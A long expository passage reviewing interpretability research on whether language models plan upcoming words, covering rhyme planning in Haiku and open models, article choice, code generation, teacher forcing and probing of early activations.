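Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the result isn't an estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The test on 25 poems doesn't provide one either, because the model could follow an injected word in a poem where it would otherwise have improvised.

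The carrot couplet is also one of the successes the researchers chose to publish. Only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying graphs, and they say the published cases are a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They present these cases as existence proofs. One good example is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

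A planned word could also be hidden in a graph's error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to capture. So a graph that shows no planned word isn't good evidence that the model improvised.

A feature that seems to match a word may cover only some of its uses. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoders grew larger. There may likewise be several features for "rabbit", so researchers who look only for the one they know could miss a plan that uses another.

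The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss the most important step in a computation. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention picks out that word because it came after "Aunt". Likewise, the graph for the couplet can't show why attention heads attend to "rabbit" at the line break. If the plan works partly by directing attention, the graph leaves that out.

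Interventions on the real model make up for some of these weaknesses because they don't depend on the graph being complete, but they test the graph only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter several features at once, try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They can predict an intervention's effects fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. The individual links between the sound of "grab it" and the final "rabbit" are therefore less certain than the finding that altering features at the line break changes the line.

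Lindsey and colleagues' intervention method also guarantees some agreement with the graph. They hold the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct links. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to agree with the graph. They also chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

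According to a project page on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money, Anthropic gave only one piece of evidence for one prompt. This overlooks the test on 25 poems, but that test relied on injection. The most informative results about the model's own plan, including the change at "like", come from the carrot couplet. As Jacopin notes, the model and its transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the full experiment.

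## The rhyming test repeated on open models

Three teams have looked for rhyme planning in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards new rhymes and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Hanna and Ameisen found that models in the Qwen-3 family plan forward to a rhyme but do little to prepare for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot couplet by improvising.

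The teams disagree partly because they mean different things by a plan, and partly because they test for preparation in different ways.

### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor, even for a modest-sized model. Maar and colleagues wanted a method that took little enough compute to use on many models, so they steered with vectors computed from averages. They chose ten rhyme families, sets of words that rhyme with one another, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, 1,050 in all. The researchers used 85 lines per family to compute the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

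To steer from family 1 to family 2, they compute

*s* = 1.5 × [ mean of **x**(*p*) over lines *p* in family 2 − mean of **x**(*p*) over lines *p* in family 1 ]

where **x**(*p*) is the residual stream at one layer and one token of the line. The token is either the last word or the line break after it. Anything that the two sets of lines share, such as being verse, cancels out in the subtraction. (The paper prints sums where its text describes averages. With 85 lines in each set, a sum would be 85 times as large.)

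The models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The team tested nearly all of them in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. For each model and pair of rhyme families, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best, so their results show steering at its most effective.

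Each model wrote a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines. Steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were poor at rhyming anyway. For a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

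The vector probably isn't just promoting a final token shared by all the words in a family. Between half and three quarters of the rhyming words are single tokens, depending on the model, and the results barely changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

They also measured how steering affects the words before the rhyme. They gave a model a couplet it had written without steering and compared its predictions at every token of the second line with and without the steering vector. In one couplet, Gemma3 27B had started the second line with "Now", and steering changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all". The rhyme can therefore affect a line as early as its second word. However, this measure also counts changes in the predictions that don't help the new rhyme.

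### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues test whether the wording of a couplet's second line helps the model reach the rhyme. They take a finished couplet, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model fill in the ending again. The remaining text contains no sign that a rhyme is due, so if the model still tends to produce the right rhyme, the wording must lead towards it.

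To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a model writes 1,000 second lines after first lines that end in "-ick" words. The experimenter removes the last word of each second line, so "And stood for years, enduring every trick" becomes "And stood for years, enduring every". The model then completes 240 of the shortened lines with "-ick" words, 180 with words from the other nine rhyme families, and 580 with words from none of the ten. The regeneration rate is 24 percent. The chance level is the average for the other nine families, which is 180 ÷ 9 = 20 lines, or 2 percent.

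An improvising model would have written "enduring every" without regard to the rhyme, so its regeneration rate should be near 2 percent even if 900 of its original couplets rhymed. A planning model's rate could still be well below 90 percent, because "enduring every" also leads naturally to "storm" or "season".

Now the experimenter steers the model towards "-ain" while it writes new second lines for the same first lines. If the shortened lines lead to 210 "-ain" words and only 25 "-ick" words, steering has changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

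In the real experiment, without steering, every model's regeneration rate was above chance. With steering, the rate for the new rhyme was close to the model's ordinary rate. This is the main evidence for backward planning in open models.

Some rhymes are common in poetry whatever comes before them, so a model might fill in "night" or "light" because a line sounds poetic. This raises the score for "-ight", but it also raises the chance level when the test is about any other rhyme family, so the comparison is still fair when averaged over all ten families.

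The topic of the couplet is harder to rule out as an explanation. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, so the second line may mention the moon, which makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the model planned a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the text of the first line stays the same, but it may not remove the problem, since many "-ight" words relate to light and darkness and some of that meaning could remain in the average. For families in which one word dominated, Maar and colleagues replaced the training lines with five lines for each of 17 words, which should dilute the meaning of any single word. A stronger control would add the same vectors in prose, where no rhyme is expected, and check whether the wording shifts just as much.

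The test also doesn't show how early the preparation starts. It removes only the last word, so a line would pass even if the model had prepared just the second-to-last word.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues studied how the rhyme influences the wording of the second line in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and looked for places in the second line where the steered and unsteered versions diverge. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", both versions begin "And stood for years, enduring". The unsteered model is then more likely to continue with "every trick", while the model steered towards "-ain" is more likely to continue with "sun and rain".

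The researchers measured this preference as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A positive difference means the model favours the first token of the steered ending. They then turned the steering off and patched in outputs recorded under steering from two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31.

| Unsteered ending / steered ending | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Effect recovered |
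|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing / bathed in a golden light | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the brick couplet, steering raises the difference from −2.6 to 5.48, a change of 8.08. Patching the two heads raises it to 4.61, a change of 7.21, or 89 percent of the steering effect. In the last couplet, patching recovers 66 percent of the effect, but the difference stays negative, so the model still favours its original ending.

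The choice between "every" and "sun" comes before the rhyme word, so these heads contribute to backward planning over two or three words. Throughout the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they usually affect the next word only towards the end. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn this information into specific words. Four couplets can illustrate a mechanism but can't show how often the model uses it. Maar and colleagues also leave open whether other models rely on so few heads.

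They also blocked attention in Gemma3 27B so that the model could not attend to particular tokens while writing the second line. The model rhymed badly when it could attend to neither the last word of the first line nor the line break. It still rhymed well with access to either one, but its regeneration scores were highest with access to both.

### Qwen-3 models fetch the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A larger Qwen-3 model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models completed them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. The rate was about 80 percent including pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

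They then computed attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, working back from the rhyme word. In the larger models, the graphs show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Later in the line, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active. These features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active, and copy that information forward. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model retrieves the sound "-ayed" partway through its own line and ends with "where the shadows laid".

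Interventions support this account of the timing. When Hanna and Ameisen raised the near-end features to five times their usual strength early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes a model put several rhymes in the line, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the same features, these models rhymed in less than 20 percent of couplets that had all rhymed before the intervention.

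Hanna and Ameisen next changed the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features for another couplet's sound at seven times their original strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then rhymed exactly with the new sound in about 40 percent of cases, or up to 60 percent if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. This is a substantial effect, since even the larger of the two rhymes exactly only 60 percent of the time without steering. The researchers conclude that the larger models plan forward.

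### Changed wording and prepared wording

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, where steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines resampled without steering. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than resampling did.

Steering can change a line's wording without making it set up the new rhyme any better. To test whether the new wording helps, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model complete each one. Unlike Maar and colleagues, they kept the first line in place and left the steering on. If the steered wording sets up the new rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often after the steered wording than after the original.

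It did not. For the brick couplet, this would mean that a model steered towards "-ain" was no more likely to produce an "-ain" word after "enduring sun and" than after "enduring every".

Hanna and Ameisen also tried the lines with the steering turned off. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100 percent of the time after the original wording, but only about 60 percent after the steered wording. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the new wording had moved away from the old rhyme, because the researchers had selected couplets whose original second lines rhymed, which almost guaranteed a score near 100 percent. For the largest model, 60 percent is also about its normal success rate on any couplet.

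One way to reconcile this with the regeneration results is that the first line and the steering already give the model strong cues about the rhyme, so the wording may add little. Removing those cues, as Maar and colleagues do, would then reveal a much weaker preparation. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a success rate of around 40 percent leaves plenty of room for helpful wording to raise it.

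The interventions may also differ in how completely they replace the rhyme. Qwen-3 models tend to represent the vowel and the final consonant with separate features, and Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search missed many of these. Any missed feature could still steer the line towards the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues' vector shifts everything that differs on average between two rhyme families, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it.

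The tests also set different standards. A model passes the regeneration test if its wording makes the right rhyme even slightly more likely than other rhymes. It passes Hanna and Ameisen's test only if the new wording does noticeably better than the old. Running the regeneration test on their steered Qwen-3 lines would show whether the disagreement comes from the test or from the intervention.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over short distances. In a minority of the largest model's couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered with such features in fragments of children's stories, one story about a girl who saw a cat changed so that she "saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

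### Gemma-2-2B and the carrot couplet

The third study gave Gemma-2-2B the opening about grabbing a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Haiku. The instruction-tuned version produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but "habit" doesn't describe a carrot well. This is the sort of ending one would expect if the model chose the last word only on reaching it.

The study uses a strict definition of planning, which requires an early feature to pass two tests. Subtracting the feature must change both "habit" and the words before it, and the feature must promote "habit" in particular. The researchers check the second test by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. No feature passed both tests at any point in the line.

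The team then manually inspected the features behind the final prediction. Some responded to sound fragments such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" itself began to matter only at the last step. Their working hypothesis is that cues from sound and theme combine at the end to select the word, as Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected to find in Haiku.

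This is good evidence that the model did not choose "habit" early, but weaker evidence that the rhyme had no influence on the earlier words. Before steering, the automatic procedure discards any feature that doesn't promote a particular future word. If the sound of "grab it" had helped to select "crunchy", the procedure would not have counted that as planning. The features also describe only the outputs of MLP layers, whereas much of the rhyme information in Gemma2 9B travels through attention heads. The researchers also applied features from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, which may have introduced some mismatch.

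### A planned sound or a planned word

Much of the disagreement is about whether a rhyme sound counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count it, because their definition requires only that an early state encode some property of the upcoming word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* requires an early state to identify the word. Hanna and Ameisen accept either a word or a concept.

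Maar and colleagues also tried steering towards a single word, with much weaker results than for rhyme families. They collected first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the couplet's final word and computed a vector from the difference between the two sets. They then steered at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so steering had to control the word itself, not only the sound. It changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B.

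The numbers are rough because they come from one prompt and from vectors derived from only a handful of lines, but they fit the other findings well. Gemma2 9B seems to represent a sound at the end of the first line, with only a weak preference for one word, and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B showed no early sign of "habit". Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break would be an example of such planning.

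Planning a specific word allows more preparation than planning only a rhyme sound. A writer who knows only that the line must end in "-ight" can avoid dead ends and favour phrases that often lead to such words, while one who has chosen "rabbit" can make the whole line about something that resembles a rabbit. The open models may therefore prepare weakly because their plans are vague, rather than because they are bad at using them.

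### Does steering the last word only change the prompt?

Steering at the last word of the first line works in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but steering at the line break has a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Success at the last word may not show planning, because adding the difference between "-ain" and "-ick" at the word "brick" might make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "pain". An improvising model could then write most of the second line as usual, look back at the altered sound when it reached the end, and choose "rain" without having planned it. Consistent with this, Ma and Rui found that every open model they tested except Gemma 3 27B keeps relying on the rhyme word while it writes the second line.

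The regeneration results are the best evidence against the objection that the model used the altered sound only when choosing the last word. If it had, the sound would not have affected the earlier words, and with the first line removed, the shortened second lines would lead to "-ain" words no more often than chance. They lead to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines lead to theirs, so the sound must have influenced the earlier words.

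This counts against pure improvisation, but steering at the last word may be equivalent to changing the prompt, because a model that had read "pain" would also write a line suited to "-ain". Last-word steering therefore adds less to the unsteered regeneration results than it first appears to, although it helps rule out the topic of the first line as the explanation.

It also leaves open what the altered state represents. A feature for "-ick" at the word "brick" may represent only the sound of "brick". Such a state can guide the next line without representing any upcoming word.

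The line break is more informative because it has no sound, so any information about the rhyme must come from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues examined Gemma2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into features much as a transcoder does. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature also tended to be active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second. An "-ight" word comes just before both line breaks, so the feature can't simply be responding to the previous word. The model seems to carry the sound forward when the couplet still needs a rhyme.

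This feature's direction can also control the rhyme. For a first line ending in "softly weep", adding it at the line break and subtracting the direction for "-eep" made the model produce the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. By contrast, a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the same family of words is not active at the line break, and steering that model there has little effect. The evidence that a state represents the coming rhyme is therefore fairly good for Gemma2 9B and much weaker for models that respond only at the last word.

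### Whether rhyme planning is universal

Maar and colleagues base their claim of universality on the regeneration test, in which all 23 models scored above chance, including models with only a billion parameters. The result is broad, but scoring above chance is a low standard, and they acknowledge that the evidence is weaker in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher than base models.

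Results from the smallest Qwen-3 models cast doubt on the claim. Steering the rhyme features of the 1.7-billion-parameter model changed its wording no more than random sampling did, although it is larger than some of the models that Maar and colleagues count as planners. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed too many of its rhyme features for steering to work, but their result still shows that planning in small models is hard to confirm by a second method. They suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, so models may acquire it only after simpler ways of improving their predictions stop helping.

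The carrot couplet is a poor counterexample to Maar and colleagues' scores, which are averages over many couplets. A model can improvise one line and plan another. Improvising "habit" shows that Gemma-2-2B doesn't always choose its rhyme word early. Showing that a rhyme never influences the words before it would require testing many couplets and including features for sound.

Researchers can also obscure these differences when they cite one another's results as "planning". Jacopin says that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning on Qwen3, but in most couplets they found only the forward half of what they define as planning.

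If a rhyme sound that affects a few words before the rhyme counts as a plan, planning is probably common in open models with several billion parameters, and calling it "universal" is only a mild exaggeration. There is much less evidence that these models choose a rhyme word before they start the line. The closest case is Gemma3 27B, where steering towards "night" or "light" worked moderately well on a single prompt.

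## Shorter plans in grammar, answers and code

In English, a writer must know how the next word begins to choose reliably between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" must therefore have some information about "accountant" before it writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen used such sentences, which require planning only one word ahead, to test the same Qwen-3 models that did little to prepare for a rhyme.

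### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The test set contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The right article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77 percent. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of the 105 "an" descriptions for which the model writes "an".

In a second task, the model continues a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The verb should be "is" because the number after it will be 1. All the models did well on the commoner forms, "a" and "are", but the rarer forms depended on size:

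| Qwen-3 parameters | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | none | very low |
| 4 billion | partial | just below chance |
| 8 billion | partial, but higher | perfect |
| 14 billion | over 80 percent | perfect |

The small models can do the subtraction, but they don't use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The small models nearly always gave the right number after the wrong verb too, with results like "there are 1 dog".

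In the 14-billion-parameter model's attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at "is" and strengthen other features that promote "an". To test this link, Hanna and Ameisen selected the features at "is" that promote the expected noun or respond mainly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero in sentences the model had completed correctly and multiplied them by five in sentences where it had failed.

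Removing the features made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a". Presumably the model uses "a" by default and needs the noun only to switch to "an". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The two mid-sized models also had far fewer noun features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right, so part of their problem may be that they don't select the noun early enough.

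"An" and "accountant" often occur together, so the output direction of the "accountant" feature might also promote the token "an". That could explain these results without any step that works back from the noun to its article. To check, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output. Removing the noun features now did less damage, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

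### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

Two of Hanna and Ameisen's results count against the objection that the model stores "an accountant" as a single multi-token item, as it might store "New York", so that writing "an" just starts the item and involves no planning. They reply that the verb task gives similar results, and "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. Also, when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40 percent of the time, so the noun doesn't depend on its usual article.

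The verb task also has a shortcut, because a model could work out that the answer is singular and choose "is" without yet representing the number 1. Maar and colleagues looked for this in Gemma3 27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model had to continue from "Now there". They steered it at the question mark, using the average difference in activations between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3.

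For the question about keys, steering made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. In this case the steering vector seems to carry the number as well as the verb. The word "is" can't explain the wrong number by itself, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers typed "is" into the prompt.

The effect was much weaker on average. Steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in 9.4 percent of cases and the number in 9.0 percent. Each answer had ten test questions, so if the keys question was one of them, it accounts for nearly all the changed verbs. Steering from 1 to 3 produced "are" 52.8 percent of the time but never "3", as one would expect if the vector mostly encoded that the answer is plural.

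Chinese measure words allow a test with more than two options. A measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is correct. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for ten different measure words, then suppressed the noun features in one sentence and added those from another. The model switched to the expected measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did better. When the researchers allowed only direct effects, the success rate fell by about half. The sample is very small, but a general singular-or-plural feature could not produce this result.

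The results were worse in Spanish. Even the largest models chose "la" correctly at most 60 percent of the time, and features for the coming noun were active in few of the sentences. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues found that a planned answer affects the article before it in all 23 models they tested. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and collected questions that strongly suggest one noun without mentioning it. They computed a steering vector from 13 questions per noun and added it at a single token, usually the last word of the question. Steering a question about elephants towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common.

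Steering controlled the noun itself less well. When a question clearly pointed to the other noun, the target noun appeared only a fraction as often as in answers to questions that pointed to it. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", especially in instruction-tuned models.

The 23 models include some with only a billion parameters, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The prompts may explain some of this difference. Maar and colleagues began every prompt with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and kept only questions that were easy for small models. Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, which usually contained "a".

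It is also unclear whether the article changes because the noun does. The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the average for "elephant" questions includes anything the model has already computed about "an", and the vector might change the article directly. To check, researchers could average over many nouns to find a direction for the article alone, remove that direction from the "whale" vector, and steer again. Until someone does this, the Qwen-3 results are better evidence that a representation of the noun selects the article, though they cover fewer models.

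### Building a phrase around a word

An article does very little to prepare for the word that follows. In their story experiments, Hanna and Ameisen got "saw a cat in the night" by boosting a feature for "night". Boosting "dream" often led to "a recurring dream" or "American dream", and boosting "own" could lead to "her own".

Among coherent outputs that contained the word, larger models built a fitting phrase more often. But their outputs were no more coherent than those of small models, and strong steering sometimes forced the word in where it made no sense. This is partly why so few outputs succeeded overall. The successful phrases also tend to be stock ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may plan for a word by promoting common phrases that end in it, which takes much less work than composing a new phrase that leads to it.

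Hanna and Ameisen also steered stories with the noun features from the article task. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. They take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that an active feature for a word amounts to a plan only when other parts of the model use it to choose the words that come before that word, which they do in some contexts but not others.

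### What the planning features represent

The features that Hanna and Ameisen call planning features appear to represent a word, not the fact that the word is coming. In the Spanish task, some of them even responded to the noun's English translation, which has no grammatical gender and so can't determine whether "el" or "la" is correct.

By the time the model reaches "is" in the accountant sentence, it has read a description of an accountant, so the "accountant" feature may only mean that the model has identified who the description fits. The feature may well also be active in "Someone who handles financial records must be careful", which never uses the word "accountant".

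The case for calling the feature a plan therefore rests on its effects: it helps select "an", and the noun follows. This is good evidence that the feature guides the next few tokens, and fairly good evidence that it concerns this particular noun. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the feature marks the noun as one the model itself will write.

### Two criteria for planning, applied to code

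The test that found no early plan for "habit" in Gemma-2-2B, from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, is meant to work for any text. Suppose the model is about to write token yₙ, and a later token yₘ is the possible target of a plan. Take a feature *f* that is active in layer *l* at an earlier position, and call its output direction W_l[*f*]. The feature counts as part of a plan if it meets two criteria:

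- **Future-token encoding:** yₘ is among the tokens that W_l[*f*] promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract a multiple of W_l[*f*] at the earlier position and let the model write on, yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears.

If a feature promotes yₘ but has an effect only immediately before the model writes yₘ, the researchers call this improvisation. They give no verdict if yₘ already appears in the prompt or if steering produces nonsense.

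They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises. One exercise asks for a function that sorts pairs such as ("English", 88) by their second value. The instruction-tuned model writes `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the second value because Python counts from zero. Features that promote "1" are already active at the word "sorted", before the model writes the comma after "marks". When the researchers subtracted these features, the model wrote `return sorted(marks)`, which sorts by subject name and fails the exercise's tests.

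The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1". The features meet both criteria, but they may represent the request rather than the code to come. The prompt asks for sorting by the "second value", and a feature for "second" could easily promote "1" in a programming context. The earliest of these features is in the model's first layer, where such a simple association is more likely than a plan. Without that feature, the model might just lose the information about what to sort by. The parts of precursor influence also overlap here, because once the model has closed the bracket, nothing in the text makes "1" likely.

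Another example shows that a feature can pass the test without being a plan. The exercise asks for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model answers with the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The paper traces the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the request. But attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the state at "find" is the same whatever the function is supposed to find, and it can't contain a plan for this formula. Perhaps subtracting a strong "2" signal there suppresses the digit later, even though the signal had nothing to do with tetrahedral numbers.

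The most convincing case is an exercise on arranging digits into the largest possible number. The model starts its code with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 promotes "sort", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. Suppressing that feature makes the model start with `max_num = 0` and return the largest single digit. This resembles the accountant sentence, because "digits" is a good first word mainly if "sort" will follow.

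The researchers classified 13 of the 60 exercises they analysed as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unlabelled. They report that Gemma-2-2B switches between the two on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next, with no clear rule. The count of 13 may be too high because of the problem with "find". The criteria can also miss plans that no single token identifies, such as a decision to use a loop.

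### Planning before and after instruction tuning

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. This is unlikely to be chance, since six failures spread at random over the 24 exercises would all be in the planning group only about one time in 80. But the planning exercises may be harder, and the researchers had selected all 24 because the instruction-tuned version could solve them.

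On the tetrahedral exercise, the base model has internal features for the "2" of the correct formula, but also for a minus sign that leads to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. On the digits exercise, it aims for "max" where the tuned model aims for "sort". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* concludes that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of target but doesn't create planning.

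Tuning doesn't always help. Among Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions recalled "an" slightly better than the tuned versions, but only the tuned versions became good at "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this reflects the training data, because the article sentences resemble ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which later training emphasises.

### Why larger models might plan more

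Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding. A model has to represent the later word and also learn what that word requires of the words before it, which is different for an article and a rhyme. On this view, models acquire separate planning skills, starting with those common and useful enough to be worth learning, rather than a general planning ability that appears at some size. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions, which is consistent with this view.

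The usual training method, teacher forcing, may also weaken the incentive to plan. The model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens, even where it would have written something else. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it incurs a loss for that one token. It then receives "an" anyway, which makes "accountant" easier to predict, so during training it never has to continue from its own mistake.

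In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Their example is a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. Suppose the paths are 1–4–7–2 and 1–9–3–5, and the model has to write the route from 1 to 5. Choosing 9 after 1 is hard because the model has to trace the path back from 5. After that, it can find each step by looking up one link in the list. During training, the model is always given the correct 9 before it predicts the later steps, so it can get them all right without learning to search.

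Only the choice of 9 then trains the model to search. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls it an open question whether ordinary language models can learn the task with teacher forcing, even though their architecture can represent a solution. Changing the training text seems to help. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) reports success on longer paths after inserting part of the later route into the training examples as a goal.

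Grammar should be easier to learn than these graphs. Training already rewards a model for representing "accountant", because it will soon have to predict that word, so it only needs to learn the link from the noun back to the article. In the graph task, it has to learn the whole search from one token. This may be why models can learn from ordinary text to choose "an", while teacher forcing could still make longer plans harder to learn.

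Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own output, as in on-policy reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for text it generates. A model that wrote "a" too early would have to continue from its own mistake. The comparisons between base and tuned models don't test this, because tuning also changes many other things. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same sentences, one with teacher forcing and one on its own output, and compare how often each writes "an" when it should.

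## Reading upcoming text from early activations with probes

In the experiments on rhymes, grammar and code, researchers start from a particular word or sound and look for its effects. Probes allow a broader search because researchers can train them to predict properties of the later text that no single feature is likely to represent, such as the length of an answer.

### Later tokens in a single state

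GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could recover later tokens, such as "York", from the model's state at a single earlier token, here "in".

Their most successful method used GPT-J itself to decode the state. They inserted the state into another run of the model, with a short prefix of trained vectors in place of the original text, and checked which tokens it predicted. At the best layers, near the middle of the network, the prediction matched GPT-J's original prediction more than 48 percent of the time. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1 percent.

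The second run also received the correct tokens in between, so the state did not have to supply everything. For example, the input already included "New" when the model predicted "York". Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. For the token after next, accuracy was 95 percent where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90 percent, and 26 percent where that confidence was below 30 percent. Later tokens were easiest to recover in the most predictable text, as one would expect even without planning.

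To write "New", the model already has to identify the city, so representing information about "York" takes no extra computation. This information is a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense, not pre-caching. A probe usually can't distinguish the two, but it can in their artificial task, where the model computes a sine from each number before it needs it. The sine is almost uncorrelated with the number, so a linear probe can't work it out from the input. When a probe found the sine in the first layer's output, the model must have computed it for later use. Wu and colleagues call such preparation "deliberate", but they mean only that training favoured it because it helps with later tokens.

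Pre-caching differs from planning, though. A feature for "accountant" that helps a model choose "an" is immediately useful, so it could be a breadcrumb, but it is also a clear case of backward planning. The stored sine is pre-caching, but it doesn't commit the model to any particular output.

### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six features of an entire response from the model's activations on the prompt. The structural features were the response's length in tokens and the number of steps in a maths solution. The content features were the animal the model would introduce into a story and the option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. The other two were whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts.

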